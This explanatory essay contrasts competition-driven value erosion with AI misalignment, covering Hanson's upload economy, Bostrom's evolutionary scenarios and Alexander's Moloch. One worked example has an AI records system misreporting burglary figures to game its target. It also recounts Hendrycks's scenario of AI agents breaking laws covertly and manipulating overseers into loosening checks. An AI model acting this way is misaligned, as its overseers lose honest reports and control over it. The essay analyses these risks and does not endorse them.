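# Competition that erodes values and AI that pursues the wrong goals: two routes to a bad future

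## What are the two routes, and how can they be told apart?

Selection-driven value loss and AI misalignment are two ways a technologically advanced civilization could lose most of what people care about. Selection-driven value loss, also called value erosion, comes from competition between agents, meaning anything that makes choices and acts on them, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Agents that give up something worth having gain resources or copies faster than agents that keep it, until few agents keep it. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what the people it works for want. Writers on the far future were discussing value erosion in the 1990s, often in relation to copied human minds, while misalignment became a main subject of technical AI safety research. The two are easy to confuse because both can lead to a world with advanced technology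 and little that anyone enjoys.

Forty family firms make furniture for the same region. Each sells a chair for 100, of which 8 pays for things the family likes and customers never notice: a workshop with daylight, apprentices who are still learning, August off. Every family hands management to an AI system that does exactly what the family asks and reports to it honestly. Then one owner who cares for none of these things drops them and sells at 92. The other firms' AI managers all accurately forecast that their firm must match the price or close within two years, and the families choose to match it. Ten years later, every surviving firm sells chairs at 92 and none still pays for the things the families liked, even though no AI system disobeyed or misled anyone.

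As an economist would point out, the 8 has gone to the buyers, who can spend it on daylight and holidays of their own. Much competition so far has worked this way, which is why cheaper chairs normally make people better off. That stops being true if the buyers are under the same pressure as the sellers and must spend every saving on surviving, or if the buyers are no longer mostly people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence to AI, puts US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and labour's share at around 60%. People can buy most of what the economy makes because they earn wages for making it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI replaces their labour, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and the 8 would then go elsewhere.

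Now take a city police force, which has no rivals. The city has 1,000 burglaries a year and records all of them. The chief tells an AI system to reduce recorded burglary. The system moves some patrols, which prevents 60 break-ins. It then reduces the recorded figure by a larger amount by lengthening the online form so that many victims abandon it, filing attempted break-ins as criminal damage, and closing complaints after one unanswered call. At the end of the year, 940 burglaries have happened but only 760 are on record, so the chief announces a fall of 24% when the actual fall was 6%.

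Human police have done something similar without AI. UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014), which announced a select committee's report, describes strong evidence that police in many areas under-recorded crime, particularly sexual crimes such as rape. The committee blamed lax compliance with the national recording standard, and its chair blamed poor leadership. According to the Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?*, the committee also condemned numerical targets for eroding the quality of the data, though the Foundation itself thought that a few targets, used with some sophistication, could improve performance. A target can be useful for a while, but problems start when people or machines push the number past the point where it tracks what it is meant to measure.

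### Principals, intentions and proxies

A principal is the person or organization that an agent acts for. The furniture family is the principal of its AI manager, and the police chief is the principal of the records system.

The usual definition of alignment comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) that an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He has since called this property intent alignment, for instance in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and skill. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants. An aligned AI could also misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or build an unaligned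 AI while trying to build an aligned one. Intent alignment does not include working out what is right. Christiano chose this narrow definition partly because he thought the broader problems were less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

He conceded that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and "what H wants" is even harder to define. He rejected inferring a system's motive from the objective that engineers trained it on, because evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not try to maximize it.

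The imprecision matters in the burglary case because the system did follow its instruction. If it hid the records because it didn't know what police chiefs want, it was aligned but mistaken. If it had every reason to know that the chief wanted fewer break-ins, and hid the records because training had rewarded low numbers, it was misaligned. The year-end numbers are the same either way, but the difference shows once the chief finds out and objects, since only an aligned system has a reason to stop.

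Recorded burglary is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In the standard notation, used in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), G is the goal, M is the proxy and ξ is the gap between them, so that G = M + ξ. If G is the fall in real burglaries, which was 60, and M is the fall in recorded ones, which was 240, then ξ is −180. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. In the harmless case, G keeps rising toward its maximum as M rises. In the "strong" case, G falls toward its minimum while M keeps rising.

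Which case applies depends on how the gap behaves when M is very high, and nobody has data from there. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when a proxy omits things that matter, optimization can trade arbitrarily large losses in them for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. It concludes that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write the true goal down in mathematics and so nobody can tell beforehand which case holds. Not knowing which case applies does not by itself make the worst one likely, though the number of things any proxy leaves out does count in the argument's favour.

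This kind of misalignment is proxy-optimizing. AI systems might also become influence-seeking, meaning that they act to gain or keep power and resources whatever their makers intended. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a scenario of civilizational failure that includes both kinds of misalignment.

### Selection, uploads and singletons

Selection did the damage among the furniture makers. The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. None of the three involves genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, restated them as variation, retention and differential fitness and applied them to web browsers, ideas and AI systems. He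 notes that retention doesn't require reproduction, because imitation is enough. In the furniture trade, the owners differed in what they spent on themselves (variation), the cheap firm kept its habits and the others copied them (retention), and the firms that did not copy would have closed (differential fitness). Selection can also improve things. In Hendrycks's example, Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome because it was slow and broke web pages.

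Even a small difference in growth can eventually concentrate wealth. Suppose two groups of firms start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows 5% a year, while the other spends a little on August holidays and grows 3%. After a century the frugal group holds about 87% of their combined wealth, and after 250 years more than 99%. The firms that kept their holidays are still nineteen times richer after the first century than when they started. Their shrinking share hurts them only if both groups need the same scarce things. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could happen with AI systems, which might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials and make necessities unaffordable even in a fast-growing economy.

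An upload is a working software copy of a particular human brain. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) imagined engineers who model each small unit of a brain and the connections between units, without understanding how the whole brain works, until the model gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs. Anyone who can run such a model can copy it, and each copy can start work at once, so Hanson expected wages to fall. Uploads are useful for telling the two routes apart because each one is a person's mind acting for itself. If a society of competing uploads goes wrong, misaligned AI is not the cause.

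Whether competition of this kind can run unchecked depends on how many powers there are. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enough agents enforce on one another. A world government is not a singleton if independent space colonies lie within its reach, because it is then only one power among several. Such a world is multipolar, meaning that several powers or many AI systems compete and none dominates.

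A singleton, a world order with one power at the top, could deliberately change which traits succeed. Bostrom lists this among its advantages, and elsewhere he describes how a population of uploads might evolve into something dismal. He also notes that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people something better, as a bad state may have today. Misalignment is possible with or without a singleton. A singleton also does not by itself end competition further down, since it can contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

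### The diagnostic test

The two routes can usually be told apart by asking whether the bad outcome would still occur if every agent did exactly what its principal wanted. In the furniture makers' case it would, since every agent already did. In the burglary case it would not, because a system that did what the chief wanted would have prevented burglaries or reported that it could not prevent many.

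The wording is stricter than intent alignment, which requires only that the AI try. The test also imagines away honest mistakes, so that whatever harm remains cannot be put down to clumsy software. And "what its principal wanted" means what the principal wanted the agent to do in the circumstances. The families would have liked to keep August; what they wanted from the manager, with a rival selling at 92, was a matching price. (Perhaps forty loyal AI managers could have arranged a truce among the families. Whether they could is a further question, and the test does not settle it.)

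A yes does not prove that competition is the cause, however. A dictator with perfectly loyal AI can ruin a country without any competitors, and that kind of misuse also gets a yes. So we also need to ask whether the outcome would still occur without pressure from rivals. The two answers together give four possible situations.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful agents** | A public library's AI system catalogues books as the librarians want, and the savings pay for longer opening hours. | The furniture makers lose daylight, apprentices and August while their AI managers obey them. |
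| **Unfaithful agents** | The police records system hides burglaries to bring its number down. | Advertising firms hand their budgets to AI agents they distrust, because rivals have done so, and the agents deceive customers and owners alike. |

Real cases will sit between the cells, since competition and faithfulness both come in degrees.

### When the routes combine

In the case of the advertising firms, competition produces misaligned AI, or at least leads to its deployment. Hendrycks describes a longer version, in which people at first check an AI system's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Meanwhile, some firms replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and their agents do better because they have more options. In the next step of his story, agents manipulate their overseers into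 giving them more freedom.

The test separates two kinds of behavior in that story. An agent that is told not to get caught and then breaks the law discreetly is doing what its principal wants. It is a faithful agent under strong competition, and it harms third parties. Misalignment enters only when the agents begin to act against their own overseers. The harm then has two necessary causes, and removing either would prevent it. If the agents were trustworthy, the loss of oversight would matter much less, and without rivals nobody would have deployed untrustworthy agents. Someone looking for a single cause will therefore find the one they expected. In other cases, each cause is enough alone. If a furniture maker's AI manager were also falsifying the accounts, fixing the manager would not bring back August.

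Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies which keep strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage and may become uncompetitive. In *What failure looks like*, states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Both are arguments from incentives, and neither measures what oversight costs. Oversight also saves money by catching expensive errors, such as a large payment to the wrong supplier. The pressure to drop checks should be strongest where bad behaviour does not show up in a firm's accounts, either because outsiders bear the harm or because the AI hides it well.

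Kulveit and colleagues also claim that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent human disempowerment, so their answer to the test is yes. But competition is only part of the mechanism they describe. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, whether or not it has rivals.

### What counts as value

Both routes threaten things people value, such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, and concern for the weak. People can compare the routes while disagreeing about how to rank these things and what makes them good, as long as they accept that having power or growing fast is different from being good. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters, for example, can ask whether pleasure would survive on each route. But someone who values growth or power for its own sake would not see the triumph of the fastest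 growers as a loss.

A thinner standard would be only whether people get what they want. Kulveit and colleagues define the "alignment" of a whole society as the degree to which it satisfies human preferences, and they decline to say whether such a system is just. The two standards lead to the same judgment about the furniture makers and the burglary victims, but they differ when selection changes what people want. Hanson expected that, after enough copying, most uploads would value life even when it was hard or short. Such uploads might be doing well by their own preferences while having almost no leisure.

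## What could go wrong in a society of competing uploads?

Hanson expected wages to fall once employers could copy uploads, because a copy of a skilled worker needs no training. He based his predictions about people's values on how far wages would fall and who would accept the lower pay.

### Copies, loans and wages

Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more minds like hers exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her possessions, her job and her marriage, and the copy would start with none of these. She might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. If lawyers earn enough, she might agree even if the copy had to start out in debt for its own hardware.

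Suppose contract lawyers earn 60,000 a year and an upload costs 2,000 a year to run, including loan repayments. One uploaded lawyer starts copying herself, and the first copies do very well. As more follow, pay falls to 30,000 and then to 10,000, but she still finds copying attractive. She stops at 4,000, because she thinks a copy living on less would be better off not existing. A second upload would stop only at 2,500, so he keeps copying himself until pay falls to about that level, and before long most contract lawyers are copies of him. There are more contract lawyers than ever, but those who held out for higher pay have lost their work.

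Hanson needed only a few such uploads for this result, as long as there were too many to fix prices together. In his later book-length forecast, *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls uploads "ems" and guesses that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once engineers had scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Economists call such a state Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. In a 2016 review for Econlib, an economics site, Bryan Caplan quoted the passage where Hanson assumes that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing. Hanson adds there that talent would stop earning a premium, since a brilliant upload is as easy to copy as a mediocre one, and that firms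 would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

In an online exchange, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes disagreed about whether a minimum wage could prevent this. They considered a world where an upload costs $1 a year to run and the law sets its wage at $100. An upload starting a business with 10,000 workers would legally have to pay them $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself instead, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of the workers would complain. Hanson doubted that any regulation could hold wages above ten times their unregulated level. Hughes replied that employers evade today's labour laws too, and that the remedy is better enforcement. Both thought enforcement would have to be global, since otherwise the work would move to wherever the law was weakest.

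Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same wage argument about AI systems that can do human work. If these systems are easier to accumulate than machines and buildings, machines and buildings become scarce by comparison and wages fall. Better technology could offset this for a time, but land and energy would eventually be the limit, because investment cannot make more of them.

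### Which people get copied

Hanson acknowledged that few productive people today would work for subsistence pay. If people's values stayed as they are, copying would stop while uploads were still fairly comfortable. But uploads who refuse low pay stop making copies, so those who accept it soon make up most of the population. Lenders speed this up because they want borrowers who will repay, and Hanson thought they would look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". He also mentioned a nastier method, in which an experimenter could drug or torture copies of one upload, restart each trial from the same saved state, and keep whatever made the copies work harder. He did not recommend this and hoped ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he expected somebody to do it if it worked.

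He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. A lineage that copies itself recklessly for company grows quickly at first but then loses out to one that invests. In the long run, selection favours whichever lineage earns the highest return on everything it spends, including on leisure. Rest that makes an upload work better would therefore survive, while "frills" that add too little to output would disappear. Most child-rearing would disappear too, because copying an adult costs far less than raising a child. Selection would also favour uploads who mind a copy's deletion no more than forgetting a drunken party, because they can take risks that others refuse.

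In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Their members are as exceptional as Olympic medallists are now, and they work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. At any moment, most uploads are short-lived copies that end, or retire to a very slow speed, after a task of a few hours. The economy doubles every month or so. Humans earn no wages, but most live comfortably on investments.

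Hanson expected some human tastes to weaken, including those for art, sex and parenting. But he thought uploads would remain recognizably human, because he assumed nobody would understand brains well enough to change them much. In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, he describes uploads who have friends and lovers, feel pride and shame, and remember long lives of success.

### Why Hanson does not call it a catastrophe

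Hughes had earlier called this future a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected that his own account was a forecast and recommended very little. He said economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is the easiest to analyse, and then ask what various policies would change. But he has also given reasons to think the outcome would be good on balance.

One is that poverty would feel different from how it has felt to poor people so far. Uploads could barely afford to exist, but they would have no hunger, illness or grime, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. He also points out that near-subsistence income was normal for almost all animals, and for almost all humans until a few centuries ago. In another Econlib (2016) post, Caplan complained that such reassurances make readers more frightened. His larger complaint was that Hanson neglected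 biological humans, the people his readers care about.

Hanson argued that total wealth would rise so fast that humans could own a shrinking fraction of it and still become much richer. They would need to own something other than their ability to work, so in 1994 he advised readers to spread their savings across mutual funds and real estate. He suggested that a government could tax uploads and give the proceeds to people without savings, though he noted that each copy taxed would be poorer than the people receiving the money.

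Hanson's deeper reason concerns how many people there would be. Suppose one policy allows a million uploads to live very well, at 100 units of happiness each, and another allows a billion to live at 1 unit each, just enough to make life worth living. The second world contains ten times as much happiness. Philosophers call the claim that such a world is better the "repugnant conclusion", and Hanson told Hughes that it had never seemed repugnant to him. He thinks it is good to create someone whose life is worth living. Raising wages far above the cost of hardware would prevent most uploads from existing, which he considers a serious drawback, though not necessarily a decisive one. Hughes held that people who might exist have no rights, so limits on copying do not wrong anyone.

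Hanson also doubts that readers should trust their dismay at such a society. He argues that our ancestors would have found our habits strange and often wrong, and that habits change less because of moral progress than because people adapt to new conditions. He concludes his summary of the book by saying that to most ems, "it seems good to be an em."

The uploads might approve of their lives, but they were selected for putting up with them, so their approval is weaker evidence than approval from a random sample would be. Hanson can reply that productive people tend to be happier, and that a selected person's happiness is still happiness. But selection directly rewards agreeing to exist at a low wage, and someone might agree out of loyalty or fear of death and then enjoy little of the life that follows. If the selected uploads do enjoy their lives, Hanson's verdict is coherent, and people who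 reject it mostly disagree with him about population ethics.

### Minds that buy their parts

Hanson's optimism depends on uploads remaining whole human minds. He wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once people could split minds into parts, and that the world after that was particularly hard to foresee. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers what might happen then.

Bostrom argued against the "Panglossian" belief that evolution will keep producing better things, because past progress is poor evidence for it. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before anyone could reflect on its prospects, every observer would still live on one of the remaining planets and see a history of steady improvement. Even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, later stages could still be worse than earlier ones. He then described two futures in which life keeps becoming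 more complex and more intelligent but loses what matters.

In the first, the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to isolate parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they sell better. An upload that does its own accounts finds it cheaper to rent arithmetic from a specialist company. Next it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it rents an executive module, which examines its goals and manages its life accordingly. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient, so others outcompete them.

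In this scenario, consciousness could disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. Each purchase is sensible, but the result may be a network of trading modules that feels nothing, either in its parts or as a whole. Most people already think that a company has no feelings beyond those of its staff and that a piece of code has none at all. A civilization could therefore contain structures cleverer than anything that exists now and still have, as Bostrom put it, "nobody there to benefit from it". He objects to the loss of consciousness, not to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

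The scenario requires that splitting minds into separate modules be profitable, and Bostrom acknowledged that it might not be. An arithmetic module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. Similarly, firms often make a component rather than buy it because dealing with suppliers adds costs. Bostrom argued only that human minds may be the best design under the limits of human neurology, and that uploads would not have those limits.

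Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* recounts a laboratory experiment that gives some idea of how much selection can strip away. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA into a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, and the strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units of genetic code to 220. A market that sells arithmetic and language is somewhat like the stocked dish, because minds that can buy these abilities don't need their own. The comparison is loose, since selection in the dish favored only copying speed and an economy rewards many different things.

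In All-Work-And-No-Fun, the second future, uploads stay conscious but do little that makes being conscious worthwhile. People enjoy jokes, music, friendship and sport for their own sake, and those tastes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help in future. Bostrom imagined that the fittest way to live could be endless drudgery, aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Hughes thought this close to Hanson's forecast, though Hanson's uploads keep their romances and some of their leisure, while Bostrom's workers have almost no such pleasures.

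### Why the present may mislead

Bostrom knew that these futures sound far-fetched to people whose lives have been getting more comfortable for generations. He argued that this comfort comes partly from evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited dispositions no longer fit the conditions we live in.

Bostrom gave the example of sperm banks. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as often as he could, but hardly any man does, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children rather than a desire for descendants as such. Those desires worked well enough before contraception, but now many couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom expected that if technology and society stayed as they are, later generations would evolve either a stronger wish for offspring or a dislike of birth control. Cultural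 selection could have the same effect more quickly. He cited the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

Incomes rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Our limited interest in having children and the time it takes to produce and raise them have kept population growth down. Uploading would remove the time limit at once, since a copy needs no childhood, and the number of uploads might double within days. Selection would then favor uploads that want to make many copies of themselves. Settling space would not provide resources fast enough. Bostrom noted that even if colonists spread at the speed of light in every direction, resources would grow only as a power of time, whereas the population could grow exponentially. Unless society limited copying, income would fall until most uploads could not afford to copy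 themselves often.

Hanson reached a similar view of the present. In *The Age of Em* he calls our time a "dreamtime" in which behaviour is unusually badly adapted, and he sees low fertility in rich countries as the clearest sign of this. The two agree that the current combination of high incomes and small families is unlikely to last without deliberate control of reproduction.

Disequilibrium explains why people are not poorer, but not whether a population that had settled into equilibrium again would have any fun. Our Pleistocene ancestors were much closer to equilibrium than we are, and they danced and told jokes. Bostrom conceded this, and considered whether such behaviour might survive as a way of showing off one's qualities by spending effort and resources, though he doubted that anyone should rely on it.

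### Extinct, or only outnumbered

Bostrom called agents that remain conscious and still enjoy things for their own sake "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. In his scenario rival types outcompete them, but he noted that being outcompeted could mean two things. Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth fell towards zero.

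Biologists and game theorists describe changing shares with the replicator equation. Let x_i be the share of type i in a population, and let f_i be its fitness, here meaning the growth rate of its numbers. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

where f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, with each type weighted by its share. A type that grows faster than the average gains share, and one that grows more slowly loses it.

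Suppose there are only two types, and eudaemonic agents, with share x, grow more slowly than the others by a constant amount s. The equation becomes

dx/dt = −s x (1 − x)

and its solution is that the ratio of eudaemonic agents to the others, x/(1 − x), shrinks in proportion to e^(−st). At a share of 50% that ratio is 1, and at 1% it is 1/99. The time from one to the other is therefore ln(99)/s, or about 4.6/s.

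If the pleasures of a eudaemonic life reduce annual growth by one percentage point, the eudaemonic share takes about 460 years to fall from 50% to 1%, and another 460 to fall to about 0.01%. If they reduce it by a tenth of a point, the fall to 1% takes 4,600 years.

An upload economy would run faster. If the other type doubles its numbers every month, and eudaemonic agents give up a tenth of that growth rate, they fall from 50% to 1% of the population in about five and a half years. If they give up a hundredth, the fall takes 55 years. Hanson guessed that his upload era would last only a year or two of calendar time. After two years, eudaemonic agents would still make up 46% of the population if they gave up a hundredth of the growth rate, and 16% if they gave up a tenth. So small differences in growth would do only modest damage within his era. Most of the selection he describes happens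 early, when investors decide whom to copy.

The equation also shows when Bostrom's two senses differ. While the total population is growing quickly, eudaemonic agents can grow in number even as their share falls, just as the firms that kept their August holidays grew richer while losing share. Once the population stops growing, as it does in a Malthusian state, a type with below-average fitness has to shrink in absolute numbers.

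The calculation assumes that nobody changes type. If 0.2% of the hard-driving majority gave up drudgery for a better life each year, and nobody went the other way, a growth handicap of one percentage point would reduce the eudaemonic share only to 20%, where it would stay. Bostrom worried more that eudaemonic agents, or their offspring, would come to want only growth.

The arithmetic also leaves out force and law. Bostrom doubted that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever against richer neighbours. But he did not think their defeat was certain, since unlike plants they can make alliances and might join the winning side. Even if secure property let them survive, he would call the result a disaster, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported far more good lives.

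Hanson accepts a future that outwardly resembles Bostrom's scenarios. He told readers who did not want many copies of themselves to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage" of descendants. He judges this future differently from Bostrom because he expects the winners to be people with lives worth living, so the resources they use are not wasted. In Bostrom's scenarios, the winners feel nothing, or little that anyone would want to feel.

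### The premise that does the work

Bostrom said he was not claiming that any of this would happen. He wanted to undermine confidence that evolution would turn out well, and thought agnosticism fitted the evidence better.

Bostrom's argument depends on what he called the fitness landscape, meaning which traits help an agent to multiply in a given environment. If drudgery and bought-in modules beat eudaemonic living there, the rest of the argument follows, including his view that only a singleton could reliably change what counts as fit. If they do not, s in the equation is zero or negative, and eudaemonic agents keep their share of the population or take over. On whether drudgery and bought-in modules would win, Bostrom wrote that we have "no strong reason either for or against this assumption". The replicator equation cannot provide such a reason, because the handicap is an input and the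 equation only gives the time the damage takes. The argument does show that we cannot infer a good outcome merely from the fact that competition has produced good things before.

### Copies that die for one another

Competition might also lead uploads to compete as groups rather than as individuals. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that selection would favour groups of related uploads whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He called these groups superorganisms, by analogy with colonies of social insects.

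The advantage comes from deleting copies. Human workers' productivity varies a great deal over a day, and they produce nothing while asleep. An employer could save an upload in the state where it works best, run a copy of that state for a task lasting less than an hour, then delete the copy and start a fresh one. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. A superorganism could also improve teaching by trying different methods on a million copies, keeping the ones that learned best and deleting the others. It could trust its members, because it could test one copy's loyalties exhaustively and delete later copies before experience changed their minds. Ordinary uploads who care about their own survival would resist all this.

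Only a few people would have to be willing to be deleted at the start. Shulman cited a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He noted that the question did not cover copies made from a common ancestor, which is the harder case for someone facing deletion. Some uploads might instead think of themselves as soldiers, willing to die because other copies would carry on their work.

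When uploads earn subsistence wages, a small productivity advantage is enough to drive out competitors. If an ordinary upload earns just enough to rent the computer it runs on, and a superorganism gets twice as much work out of the same computer, the superorganism can offer nearly double the rent, and the ordinary upload can no longer afford to run. A country could ban superorganisms, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks, it would soon fall behind. Shulman added a case in which superorganisms have an advantage without being more productive. Two powers each have weapons that could destroy the other, and whichever strikes first would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. A superorganism would have less reason to hold back, because it would lose only copies that it can replace, while uploads who care about themselves would each face a 90% chance of death.

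Hanson's uploads similarly make copies for short tasks and then end them, which he estimated cuts costs by a factor of two or three. He also mentioned that whatever a copy learned is lost when it ends, and that a large family of copies has less variety of thought, which could hurt it in creative trades. Shulman called his own paper a very brief sketch and did not estimate how large these losses might be.

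Whether superorganisms are a loss depends partly on what one thinks of the copies, who might be conscious and content for the hour they exist. Shulman worried more about where competition among superorganisms could lead. A software change might raise output but also risk insanity or a shift in values. A superorganism that declined the change could fall below subsistence, so others would adopt it. After enough such changes, the population might have no value by the standards of earlier uploads or humans.

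He thought the same loyalty could also help end the competition. Billions of copies with one stable set of motives could staff a government, or jointly inspect a rival's territory to enforce a treaty. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would keep their motives from drifting and stop them from carrying secrets home. Superorganisms would therefore make a singleton easier to build. In Shulman's view, that lowers the risk of unrestrained competition but raises the risk of a permanent government with terrible aims, so he recommended carefully choosing the first people to be uploaded.

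## Is competition a trap everyone wants to leave, or a contest some want to win?

Shulman's copied inspectors could enforce a treaty against unrestrained competition, but only if the competitors had agreed to one. Among Hanson's uploaded lawyers, the woman who stops copying herself when pay falls to 4,000 would sign at once, since a limit on copying would save her job. A lineage that copies itself because it likes being numerous would refuse. Much of the writing about value erosion treats these two cases as one problem.

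### Traps that nobody chose

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the best-known essay on the subject, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He uses the name Moloch for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. The name comes from an ancient god of child sacrifice, who stands for the evils of modern civilization in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander's purest example is an imaginary country with two rules. Everybody must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everybody must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticizes one or fails to enforce one. Even without a dictator, people obey because they expect their neighbours to enforce the rules, and the neighbours enforce them for the same reason.

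The essay has fourteen more examples, most of them from real life. Countries pay for armies that they would not need if their neighbours had none. Couples take second jobs to bid for houses near good schools, but end up with the houses they would have had anyway and less time with their children. In a fanciful case, rats reach an island full of food, and some of them compose great works of art. When the population reaches ten thousand, food runs short, and a sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging has more surviving offspring, until after enough generations no rat makes art.

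Alexander thinks values erode in all these cases because those who give up something of value for an advantage displace those who keep it. Once everyone has made the trade, their relative positions are about the same as before, but what they gave up is gone. If the competition is strong enough, he expects this to continue until people have nothing left to trade.

He gives four reasons why it has not already happened. Sometimes resources are plentiful, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and the first animals to find it feast until others arrive and multiply. People also have physical limits, so a slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work done. Competitors often have to please somebody. An Ethiopian coffee plantation, for example, loses its American customers if it makes bad coffee and its pickers if it pays too little. Finally, people coordinate through governments,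 guilds and social codes, which combine an agreement with a way to punish those who break it.

Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three. Minds that can copy themselves would use up any surplus, drugs could push bodies further, and a coffee-picking robot would remove the need to attract pickers. He is less sure about coordination, because technology also helps people organize. But he thinks coordination would be useless against a hostile superintelligence, and he hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and can suppress all competitors.

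Other bloggers thought this too gloomy. Alexander imagines a pesticide that raises the plantation's yields but secretly makes customers sick, and he assumes the owners will use it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* quotes that passage as an example of the gloom people fall into when they forget that the world does not actually work this way. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish, whereas Alexander seems to assume 100%. Both replies are convincing where profits leave some slack, because an owner who refuses to poison anyone can then accept a lower return and stay in business. They are weaker in an economy like that of Hanson's uploads, where a worker who earns slightly less cannot pay for the computer it runs on.

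### A race between the stars

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a competition with no slack. Hanson wanted to know whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our part of the universe and left it looking as empty as it does. In his model, colonists send out "seeds", which might be tiny probes or large ships. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows a colony, which then launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it.

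A colony stays at its oasis for a time s and accumulates resources R(s). Each seed costs C to launch, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight. The expected number of daughter colonies is then

G = R(s) / (C × A)

if the destinations are still empty. The time from one landing to the next, T, is the stay plus the flight, so a lineage that travels a distance x in each generation advances at a speed of x/T.

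Suppose a colony has 1,000 units of resources and each seed uses 10. It can launch 100 seeds, and if one in 25 survives, it founds four new colonies. A rival lineage could leave earlier with fewer resources, or fly faster and lose more seeds. It would found fewer colonies, but they would be further ahead. As long as G, the number of new colonies each colony founds, is above 1, some lineage can accept a lower G to advance faster. The lineage at the front is therefore eventually the one with the highest x/T at G equal to 1. At that point each colony uses its resources to launch many seeds, and on average only one of them founds a new colony.

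Hanson compared the result to a wildfire. The front uses up whatever supports fast growth and leaves behind resources too slow to exploit, like tree trunks after the kindling has burned. Colonists who fall behind and keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up instead of stopping to build lasting civilizations. An observer in a region the front had passed might see an untouched star system surrounded by quiet space.

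This outcome depends on many generations of selection. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range colonization that takes only a few generations, where competition might lead to different strategies.

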